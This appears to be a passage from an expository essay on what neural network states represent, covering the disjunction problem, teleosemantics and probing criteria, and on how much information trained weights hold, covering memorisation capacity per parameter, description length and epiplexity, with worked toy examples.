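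Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system has misrepresented where the object is. But their visual states depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's, so a measure of statistical dependence would not reveal the error.

Changing one weight in the toy network gives a numerical example of the difficulty. Let a be 1 when a picture shows a dog and b be 1 when it shows a fox at dusk. If we raise the b-to-h weight from 1 to 2, then h = 2a + 2b. The output is still 1 when h is at least 2.

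| Dog (a) | Fox at dusk (b) | h | Output | As a report of "dog" | As a report of "dog or fox at dusk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | right |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | right | right |

If a and b are independent fair bits, the output carries 0.31 bits about whether there is a dog and 0.81 bits about whether there is a dog or a fox at dusk. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, the output therefore represents "dog or fox at dusk", and firing at a fox at dusk is not a mistake. The same reasoning rules out mistakes by any detector, since its firing correlates perfectly with the full set of things that make it fire. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that anyone making claims about what large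 models represent has to address it.

They add that a dog triggers the state through a chain of causes, and correlation alone does not determine which link in the chain the state represents. The state depends on the dog, the light the dog reflects and the image that light forms. In a vision network, it depends most closely on the pixels. Baker and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture.

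### Dretske's learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of information by looking at how a state acquires its role. While a child is learning to recognise dogs, correction makes some internal state correlate with the presence of dogs. Learning fixes the state's content, so if a fox triggers the same state a year later, the state still means "dog" and is wrong.

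The idea that learning fixes what a state represents fits a trained network fairly well, because its weights stop changing at a definite moment, whereas nobody can say when a child has finished learning. If a detector fires for both dogs and foxes at dusk, but its training pictures included no foxes at dusk, then it fired only for dogs during training. Its content is therefore "dog", and it is wrong when it later fires for a fox.

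Fodor replied that the detector would also have fired for a fox at dusk during training if one had appeared. Once we count the inputs that could have occurred, the state was correlated with "dog or fox at dusk" all along. In the modified toy network, the weight from b is 2 whether or not any training picture has b = 1. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats Dretske's project as the most sustained attempt to get from information to representation, and locates the project's difficulty at this step.

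In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied more on function to explain how a state can be wrong. Learning puts a state in control of some behaviour because of what the state indicates, and indicating that thing becomes the state's function. The state can then fail to perform that function, even if it would have failed in the same way from the start.

### Functions from a history of selection

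Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan set out in 1984, explains what a state represents by its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. On this view, an internal state also gets its function from the history that preserved it, and it represents what it has the function of indicating or of enabling the organism to deal with.

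Frogs snap their tongues at little black flying things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses this example to show how precisely history can specify a task. Frogs kept the habit because such things have tended to be nutritious, so a frog that catches an inedible black speck has failed. Errors may even be common. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that prey animals may often react to a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed attack. An alarm that is right one time in twenty can still represent a predator, even though it correlates better with rustling leaves.

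According to Nicholas Shea, an internal state represents something when it has an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and takes part in an internal process that performs a task. An activity counts as a task, rather than something the system merely happens to do, if a stabilising process has favoured it. That process can be natural selection, but it can also be learning from feedback or the activity's contribution to keeping an individual system going.

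If training counts as learning from feedback, two networks with the same weights can differ in content. Suppose three modified toy networks all finish training with a weight of 2 from b to h, but for different reasons:

| Training pictures | Why the weight from b is 2 | Firing for a fox at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| No foxes at dusk | It is the random starting value, which training never changed | Error |
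| Foxes at dusk, labelled "not a dog" | Training was reducing the weight but stopped too soon | Error |
| Foxes at dusk, labelled "dog" | Training raised the weight to fit the labels | Correct |

In the first case, b was always 0, and plain gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weight on b never changed. The response to foxes is an accident that no process favoured. In the second case, training worked against the response. This is awkward for the learning-period account, since the state never corresponded to dogs alone, even during training, but a function can exist before anything performs it well. In the third case, training favoured firing for foxes at dusk, so the state represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is right.

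One could say that the third network is wrong too, because the people who labelled the pictures meant to pick out dogs. Their intentions could give the network's output a function, just as intentions give a thermometer its function. But intentions can do little to give a hidden unit a function, because nobody had any intention for it.

### Content from structure

On structural accounts, what a state represents depends on its position in a structure of related states that corresponds to a structure in the world. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in one particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the relations among the cells correspond to the relations among the places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this internal map to find the shortest way to a goal.

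Trained language models have many such structures. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to BERT and two similar models, and found that the similarities among the resulting activations modestly matched those among the colours. Other researchers found directions in activation space that correspond to the dates of events or the positions of cities.

But correspondences are easy to find. The four values of h in the original toy network, 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be matched in order with the floors of a four-storey building, the gospels in the New Testament or any other four things in a row. Nearly all defenders of structural accounts therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, and Williams divides this requirement into two conditions. Processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states, and the system's success must depend on how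 well those relations match the thing represented. The order of the values of h meets the first condition, because the output depends on whether h is above or below a cut-off. It fails the second for floors and gospels, because they make no difference to whether the network reports the value of a correctly.

The condition about success is hard to test in a language model. Words for similar colours appear in similar contexts, so activations that match the statistics of words will also match colours to some extent. The modest match that Abdou and colleagues found could therefore mean that the activations represent colour imperfectly, or that they represent how people use colour words well. This is the disjunction problem applied to structures instead of single states.

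Williams proposes to test whether a model represents facts or word statistics by intervening where the two differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. One could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true pairs of countries and capitals or the common pairings of words more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that a probe linked to the cities' true coordinates, and the models became markedly worse at naming each city's country. Pushing towards those values helped only slightly. The experiment had no matching test for word statistics, so it shows that the geographical directions affect the models' answers, but not that those directions represent geography.

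Landau and Keren make a similar complaint about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). Large models of different kinds tend to treat the same inputs as similar, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that agreement between two models doesn't establish what either one represents. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the larger number of chance correlations in larger models, much of the agreement disappeared, although agreement in more local structure remained.

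### Does training confer functions?

Structural accounts need something to settle which correspondence counts, and Shea and Williams both look for it in the system's history. For networks, a good deal therefore rests on the argument that training confers functions:

1. If a process keeps a disposition because of an effect it has, producing that effect is a function of the disposition.
2. Training keeps a network's weights because of their effect on the loss.
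3. Some internal states lowered the loss because they carried information about a certain property.
4. So carrying that information is a function of those states, and they misrepresent when they occur without the property.

The opening premise is the core of teleosemantics, and anyone who rejects it will also reject the verdicts about frogs. The premise about training is specific to networks. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) defends a version of it, mainly to stimulate ideas. By the paper's definition, a process is cumulative selection if a system's state varies, some states persist longer than others, and each state resembles the one before. Stochastic gradient descent meets all three conditions. Random batches of examples make the weights vary, weights near an optimum change less than weights far from it, and small steps keep successive states similar.

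One objection is that selection works on blind variation, whereas the gradient steers each change towards a lower loss. The paper answers that breeders also steer variation, and their work still counts as selection. A better answer may be that the premise doesn't need blind variation. It needs the weights to have their values because of their effect on the loss, and the gradient calculates that effect. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, but note that learning is enough on some prominent accounts.

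The premise about internal states is the one that needs evidence in each case. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks kept information about verb tense even when it was useless for their task, so finding information in a state does not show that training kept the state because of that information. Intervening on the state can show that the output now depends on it, but not why training kept it. Repeating the intervention on weights saved earlier in training would help answer that.

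*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* raises the more general worry that teleosemantics assumes a system that is already organised to use content. A network with random weights has no such organisation. But training can shape the layers that produce a state and the layers that read it together, so it is not obvious that either has to come first.

#### Shortcuts

Training reinforces whatever lowers the loss. If every dog in the training pictures stands on grass, a unit that responds to green texture will lower the loss as well as one that responds to dogs. It seems odd to say that training gave the green-texture unit the function of indicating dogs.

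The frog example suggests a reply. Frogs respond to small black shapes, but the response survived because it got them food. Likewise, people labelled the pictures by whether they showed dogs, and responding to green texture lowered the loss only because dogs appeared with it. On this reading, the unit represents dogs and is wrong when it responds to an empty lawn. Other teleosemanticists, such as Karen Neander, give more weight to what a state normally responds to. They would probably say that the unit correctly represents the lawn's green texture, and that the mistake happens later, when the network treats green as a sign of a dog. Harding notes that philosophers of this school usually deny that an unhelpful environment alone can cause misrepresentation.

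Both readings place an error somewhere in the network, so the objection does not refute the argument. It does show that a state's function may differ from the label a researcher would give it, and that training history alone may not be enough to determine which interpretation is right. How the rest of the network uses the state is also evidence. If other units use it to describe the background of pictures, "grass" is the better interpretation.

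#### A network with no history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" behaves as the person would, but has no evolutionary or personal past. If a state's history determines what it represents, none of Swampman's states represents anything. The equivalent for networks is a file of random numbers that by chance matches the weights of a trained model. It would give the same outputs as the trained model for every input, and the same results under every probe and intervention. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from this file because its weights come from training.

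Those who think content depends on history can accept the conclusion. A hollow worn in mud by rain may have exactly the shape of a footprint without being one. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that it would acquire some by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. This reply works less well for a network whose weights no longer change. Such a network might still acquire functions if people kept using it because its answers were good, since those answers would then contribute to its persistence.

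The alternative is to leave history out. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than success because someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto upside down still has a map, even though they get lost as reliably as another reader arrives. The accidental network meets these conditions if the trained one does. However, the disjunction problem comes back. In the modified toy network, h carries information both about dogs and about the disjunction "dogs or foxes at dusk", and the output responds more robustly to the disjunction.

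#### Fine-tuning

Most chatbots go through more than one kind of training. Pre-training adjusts the weights to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. Williams argues that the two stages set different tasks. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw". A model whose only task is to predict text would still be right to continue "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", but a model that people had rewarded for true answers would be wrong to do so.

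On a historical account, a state's content ought to change when its history does, just as an organ can take on a new function as it evolves. So even if fine-tuning can change what counts as an error, content need not be too unstable to be worth ascribing. The change may also be smaller than it looks. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text might still compute the real capital as an intermediate step, for instance before imitating a writer who is bad at geography. The function of that step would be to track the world, even though the model's overall task was to predict words.

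Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They argue that feedback for truthfulness gives a model the ultimate function of stating facts. The case for such a function is weaker without this feedback, although they think examples in a prompt, or training on the moves of a game, might sometimes be enough. They deny that adding pictures is enough, because CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, has no obvious source of a function that concerns the world beyond its data.

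The shortcut objection also applies here. Raters reward answers they believe are true, so raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". A defender can reply, as Shea does about the flies, that the raters' approval depends on truth in the cases that explain why the practice works. This is plausible for capital cities but much less so for questions that raters often get wrong.

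### Harding's criteria

Researchers who want to test a claim such as "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" need criteria they can apply before philosophers agree on the role of history in representation. Harding proposes an experimental test for each of three conditions that most accounts share. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

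The information condition holds if a probe can predict the property on new inputs with a loss below some threshold. An intervention then tests whether the model uses this information by making the probe less certain about the property while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the model does use it, performance should get worse in a way that fits the property. For "The man with the children", a model might give "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses the number of the subject, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% for "was" would also worsen performance, but it would not show that the model uses number.

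To test for misrepresentation, the researcher edits the activations so that the probe's prediction moves towards the truth. Let p be the true distribution over labels, g(x) the probe's prediction from the activations x, and x′ the edited activations. The edit has to satisfy

D(p ‖ g(x′)) < D(p ‖ g(x)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction is from the truth. When one label is certainly correct, D is simply the probe's log loss. Suppose a probe gives "waltzes" a 20% probability of being a noun before the edit and 90% after it. D then falls from 2.32 bits to 0.15. If BERT now judges the sentence more likely to be grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. If its judgement stays the same, the explanation fails, at least for those activations.

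This separates error from ignorance, since a network with no information about parts of speech cannot be wrong about them. Geiger and colleagues apply the same three conditions to a task that compares two pairs of items. They find it natural to say that part of a small network misrepresents two different items when it treats them as the same, and they suggest that this helps explain the network's wrong answer.

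The tests can't be carried out in full, because the edits would have to work for every plausible probe and leave every other property unchanged. Harding suggests training several probes as a sample and controlling for a limited list of properties, so the evidence comes in degrees. A more basic limit is that the results depend on the task, which Harding stipulates as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. For the modified toy network, a researcher who scores outputs by "dog" will find that lowering h for a fox at dusk improves the output, and will conclude that h was wrong, while one who scores by "dog or fox at dusk" will find no error. The method can locate a mistake once someone has specified what the network is supposed to do, but it leaves that question to the theories of content.

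### How many interpretations does a network allow?

All these answers rely on facts outside the network, namely its history, its surroundings or a task that someone has chosen. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) asks how far a network's internals alone could determine what its states represent. The question is motivated by the view that a brain's state determines the content of conscious experience without anyone interpreting that state. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation R as the conditional entropy H(I|R), where I is its interpretation. The ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if R leaves ten interpretations equally likely, and zero if it leaves only one.

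Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each network had ten output units, one per digit. Lässig then shuffled the output units and tried to work out which was which from the weights leading into them, using only the similarities between units. To do this, Lässig averaged the similarity tables of five networks whose units were known, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's units to find the one that best matched the average.

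The method identified every output unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. It identified 38% in networks with ordinary training and 12% in untrained networks, close to the 10% expected by chance. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well, so a network can perform well without having a structure that identifies its output units. With only two units, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two units is the same in both directions and so can't be used to distinguish them.

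The input layer has 784 units, one per pixel, too many to try every ordering. Lässig instead trained a decoder on networks whose pixel positions were known, and used it to predict how far a shuffled input unit's pixel lay from the centre of the image. The decoder reached an R² of 0.844 for networks with ordinary training, 0.695 for those trained with dropout, and about zero for untrained networks. Distances from the centre have a standard deviation of about 4 pixels, so an R² of 0.844 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 pixels.

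At least four pixels lie at any given distance from the centre, so even a perfect score on distance would not identify the pixel a unit receives. Lässig also converts the result into a reduction in ambiguity of at least 65%, but this percentage depends on the unit of length. Lässig rescales the distances to have a variance of 1, whereas the same formula gives about 33% with distances in pixels. The absolute reduction is about 1.3 bits in both units.

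One objection is that both methods are outside decoders, built from networks whose units someone had already labelled, so they may impose the structure they report. Lässig replies that they discover it, whereas a convention imposes the reading of a string of bits as a picture. The matching method's success across networks with different hidden layers is good evidence for this, because it could not have worked so well if the structure were not there to find. Lässig accepts that the experiments measure ambiguity given a context, since the decoder is set up in advance to find a particular thing in digit classifiers. Another decoder used the weights of dropout networks to identify whether they had learned digits or items of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy, so some of the context may be recoverable too.

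The structure determines only a unit's place among the other units. Training treats the ten classes as ten positions in the output and doesn't use their names. If someone had collected the same images as ten symbols of a secret alphabet, with the round one standing for a vowel, the same training run would have produced the same weights. A decoder given only the weights therefore couldn't determine whether the round symbol stood for the number zero or the vowel. The names came from the reference networks, whose labels Lässig supplied.

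One can reply that a unit's content is its similarities to other units, and that "zero" and "vowel" are names people add. This view is consistent and suits a theory of experience better than a theory of reference, but it does not yet explain how a unit can be wrong. When the unit for 4 fires at a badly written 9, this is a mistake only if the unit represents fours rather than everything that makes it fire. The similarities between units are the same either way, so they cannot determine which it represents.

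## How much information the weights hold

A network's weights hold everything it has kept from training, although what its states represent may depend on facts outside the network. The weights are stored in a file that has a size, so it seems easy to say how much information they hold.

### Why the file size is not the answer

A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. The file is just as large before training, when the weights are random numbers. A short program can regenerate those numbers from a seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom generator.

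*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the related case of a model with billions of weights trained on only a few examples. One could describe this model briefly by giving the seed, the examples and the training procedure. Tools that compress weights directly do not find this short description, because the weights show no obvious regularity. The best of these tools reduce a language model to 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss of performance, but the compressed size still grows with the number of weights, however little the model has learned. The file size is therefore only an upper limit on how much information the weights hold.

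Entropy alone does not give an answer either, because a trained model has only one set of weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?* that entropy cannot be measured from a single sample. To get a number, one has to say what else the weights could have been. If the seed could have been different but the training data could not, the entropy of the weights reflects only the randomness of the seed. If the data could have been different and training is deterministic, the mutual information between data and weights equals the entropy of the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that this mutual information can be infinite. This is the same problem of determinism as before, with the training set as the input and the weights as the output.

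The number of bits needed to send a network's weights depends on the weights and on the probability distribution that the sender and receiver have agreed on beforehand. The best code for a distribution P uses about log₂(1/P(w)) bits to send weights w. For example, a 16-bit weight equal to 0.75 takes 16 bits if P makes all 65,536 patterns equally likely, but 1 bit if P gives 0.75 a probability of one half.

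### Bits needed to keep the loss low

Achille and colleagues ask how precisely one has to write the weights down. If a small change to a weight leaves the loss as it was, a rough value will do. If a small change ruins the predictions, the exact value matters and takes more bits. Their definition uses two distributions. P, chosen before anyone sees the training data, fixes the code. Q, chosen afterwards, is a spread of values around the trained weights that shows how much imprecision to allow. For a given number β, one looks for the Q that minimises

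E[L(w)] + β D(Q ‖ P).

Here E[L(w)] is the average training loss of weights drawn from Q, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe weights to the precision of Q with the code that P defines. The value of D at the minimum is the information in the weights at level β. A larger β penalizes each bit more heavily, so the best Q becomes wider and the loss rises.

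In the toy network, for example, the weight from b to h is 1, but any value from 0 up to (not including) 2 leaves every output unchanged. If P is uniform between −8 and 8, and Q is uniform over the values that leave the outputs unchanged, then D is the logarithm of the ratio of the two widths, log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. The table gives D for each weight when the others keep their original values.

| Weight | Harmless values | Cost if P covers −8 to 8 | Cost if P covers −1,024 to 1,024 |
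|---|---|---|---|
| a to h | 2 or more | 1.4 bits | 1.0 bits |
| b to h | 0 up to 2 | 3 bits | 10 bits |
| c to g | any | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| h to output | 1 up to 2 | 4 bits | 11 bits |
| g to output | 0 up to 1 | 4 bits | 11 bits |

The weight from c to g takes no bits to specify, since c never reaches the output. The zero weight from g to the output does take some bits, because it keeps c out of the answer. A file would use the same number of bits for each of the five weights.

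Achille and colleagues stress that P and Q are arbitrary, and compare choosing them to choosing a unit. The comparison is slightly inexact, because units convert by a fixed factor. Between the two codes in the table, the encoding of one weight grows from 3 bits to 10 while that of another shrinks from 1.4 to 1.0. If P had covered only the values from 0 to 2, the weight from b to h would have needed no bits.

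Some choices of P and Q give familiar quantities. If P is the average of Q over all the datasets that might have been used, the expected number of bits equals the mutual information between the weights and the data. Nobody can calculate this for a real network, because it requires a probability for every possible training set. If P and Q are both Gaussian, the number of bits depends on how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. A weight takes roughly one more bit each time the curvature quadruples, because the tolerable error halves. This version is related to Fisher information and is practical to estimate. But Achille and colleagues found that it exceeded the mutual information by orders of magnitude, even in a model with a single parameter. They therefore attach little importance to any one value and look at how the number of bits changes with β.

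### Bits saved on the training data

Morris and colleagues measure the training data instead of the weights. They ask how much shorter a description of the data becomes for someone who has the model. For a text x and a model with weights θ, the saving is

K(x) − K(x|θ),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. They estimate it from the model's own predictions. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits with a standard compression method called arithmetic coding.

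Not all of this saving is memorisation. A model that can do arithmetic will save many bits on a line stating the value of 2¹⁰⁰, even if that line was never in its training data. Morris and colleagues therefore bring in a reference model r, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. The memorised part, which they call unintended memorisation, is what the trained model saves beyond the reference:

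K(x|r) − K(x|r,θ).

Suppose a passage takes 1,000 bits in a plain code, 200 with the reference model and 150 with the trained model. The trained model saves 850 bits compared with the plain code. The 50 bits it saves beyond the reference model are memorisation of this passage, and the other 800 are generalisation.

The result depends on which reference model is used. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data, including everything the smaller model had seen. If the reference model has also memorised a passage, the method counts the smaller model's memory of that passage as general knowledge.

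#### Random strings

Random data avoids this difficulty because it contains no general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704 bits. If a trained model can be used to encode its training sequences in fewer bits, the reduction must come from memorisation.

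The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached a limit of about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, equivalent to the content of some 36,000 sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the weights that would store the most.

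The models behind these figures used 16-bit numbers. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 bits, the average amount stored rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the file size added 9% to what the models could store, so most of the extra bits were not used to store information.

#### Ordinary text

On web text with duplicates removed, memorisation rose with the amount of data until the models roughly reached their capacity. It then fell, as patterns that help predict many passages replaced details of single ones. The passages the models still memorised were mostly unusual. One of the most strongly memorised sequences in a 20-million-parameter model was in Japanese, and the model could produce all of it from a single token.

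These experiments also show that what a model has memorised differs from what it can be made to output. When the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, and Morris and colleagues conclude that generalisation explained the successful completions. In other cases, a simple test based on the loss could tell training passages from others almost perfectly although the model reproduced none of them exactly, so the weights held enough information to identify those passages but not to reproduce them.

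### Two bits, or less than one

Other experiments have produced quite different figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted the facts that models learned. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short English biographies of them. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits. With the other attributes and a random pronoun, the total is about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. The city where someone works adds no information because the employer determines it. The wording of the biographies is also left out of the total, since it varied at random and the models did not have to remember it.

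Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact. The result held across several architectures, and they describe it as a "universal rule" for that amount of training. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. When each useful fact appeared 100 times but seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

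Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, obtained 0.785 bits per parameter using two-layer transformers and short inputs with random labels. They counted only the bits in the labels. A label drawn from 115 tokens, for example, takes 6.8 bits. The model receives the input and does not have to reproduce it. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, counted every token in a sequence.

The studies count different things, which explains part of the difference between their results. The amount of training explains more of it, as the drop from 2 bits to 1 shows. The scoring can matter just as much. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. It reports 2.00 bits per parameter for one model, but zero for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the largest dataset. Because the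 smaller model was built for language, it initially needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that contains 704 bits of information. Training reduced that to about 840 bits for unseen random sequences. The adapter had clearly learned something, but the measure counts only reductions below 704 bits.

It also matters which parameters one counts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. Each fact linked two entities by one of three relations, and every entity had its own token. In the largest case, 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities contain

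49,920 × log₂ 16,640 ≈ 700,000 bits.

The smallest successful model had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table. Counting only those gives about 152 bits per parameter, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. The embedding table, which lists the vector for every token, had another 316,000 parameters, and including them lowers the figure to 2.2 bits. With all parameters included, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and the five smallest gave between 0.72 and 1.80.

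The agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li at about 2 bits is interesting because the two studies used very different models and training methods. But Basareh and colleagues also found that the models needed many more parameters to store the same facts when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned. A figure in bits per parameter depends on the architecture, the training procedure, the kind of data and the way of counting. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 and 3.6 as the approximate ends of one range, 2 to 4 bits, that links a model's size to the facts it can store. But the two figures measure different quantities, so the true value for factual knowledge need not lie between them.

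### What 8 billion parameters could hold

The figure of 3.6 bits still allows a rough estimate of scale. For a model with 8 billion parameters,

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at around 7 terabytes. That is nearly 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity, so the model can hold about one bit for every 520 tokens. Seven terabytes is low for raw text, since it allows only 3.7 bits per token, about what one would expect after good compression.

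This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the random-string experiments had 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than 8 billion, and trained for a million steps on data with no patterns. There is some indirect support from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well the model's loss would separate its training texts from other texts. For three dataset sizes, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 and observed 55, 71 and 96, where guessing would score 50. The support is indirect because they tested a formula that includes the capacity, not the capacity itself. A large language model may also hold much less than it could, since developers usually stop training well before the weights are full.

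Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the weights cannot hold a complete copy of the training text, though they could hold a copy of any particular text. At 3.7 bits per token, a novel of 130,000 tokens would need about 480,000 bits, or one part in 60,000 of the estimated capacity. Some models can reproduce long passages from certain books.

### Epiplexity

A model that has memorized random strings stores a lot of information, but none of it helps with any other task. Epiplexity, a measure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, is meant to exclude such content and count only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn.

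Let X be a random dataset, and let M be a program that assigns a probability to every possible value of X and runs within a time limit T. Writing down the program takes |M| bits, and writing down the data with its help takes log₂(1/M(X)) bits. Let M* be the program that minimises the expected total,

|M| + E[log₂(1/M(X))].

The epiplexity of X is the length of this best program, S_T(X) = |M*|. The remaining part is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/M*(X))], which measures the content that looks random to an observer with that much time.

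A million tosses of a fair coin have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also counts as almost entirely random. Its Shannon entropy is no greater than the length of the seed, but an observer who cannot work out the seed in the time available has to treat every digit as unpredictable.

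Epiplexity is defined for a dataset and a time limit, not for a particular set of weights. It is relevant to weights because a trained network can serve as the program M, and the length of the network's shortest description then estimates |M*|.

#### Estimating it from a loss curve

Finding the best program is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues train networks of different sizes and estimate how many bits it takes to describe each one. The simpler of their two methods uses the online code that Voita and Titov applied to probes. The receiver trains the same model as the sender while decoding the data, so the code conveys both the data and the trained model. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) had used this approach on images of handwritten digits. The code compressed the labels to 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of their original length, without encoding the weights explicitly.

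To separate the model from the data, one subtracts what the data would cost with the final model. If p_i is the model's prediction just before it trains on the piece z_i, and p_M is the final model's, then

|M| ≈ Σ [log₂(1/p_i(z_i)) − log₂(1/p_M(z_i))].

On a plot of the loss during training, the estimate of the information in the model is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose a model trains on 4 million tokens, and its loss averages 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token over the four successive millions. Encoding the data as the model trains takes 21 million bits. Encoding the same data with the final model, whose loss is 4, would take 16 million, so the estimate is 5 million bits. On random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. The estimate is also small when the data is so simple that the loss drops at once.

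Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper limit on the true one, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. Yang and colleagues have since proved that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the estimate is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code based on the distribution that training produces. Language models trained on a single pass through a huge collection of text fit that text much less closely.

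The other method, requential coding, produces an actual code for a model. A student model generates random samples, and a procedure picks one so that the chosen sample follows the distribution of a teacher model, usually one trained on real data. The student trains on that sample, and the process repeats. The receiver can regenerate all the samples from a shared seed, so the message only has to identify the chosen one. Each choice takes about D(teacher ‖ student) bits, which is close to zero once the two models agree.

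The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, although the two usually rank datasets in a similar order. With the requential code, Qiu and colleagues compressed language models trained with the most efficient balance of model size and training data to around 1 bit per parameter. They also found that among models with the same loss, the larger ones had much shorter codes, which is another reason to distrust any fixed number of bits per parameter.

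Finzi and colleagues used the requential code to compare web text, records of chess games and small images. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, but it was still a tiny share of the text's total information.

### Where AlphaZero's information comes from

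AlphaZero, which learned to play without human games, is the hard case for all these measures. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while the network has tens of millions of parameters. Suppose the rules take 300 bytes, the training program takes 10,000, and there are 30 million weights of 32 bits each. The rules and program then total 82,400 bits, and the weights 960 million. Since the program can produce the weights from the rules and a seed, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most slightly above 82,400 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of the space they take up.

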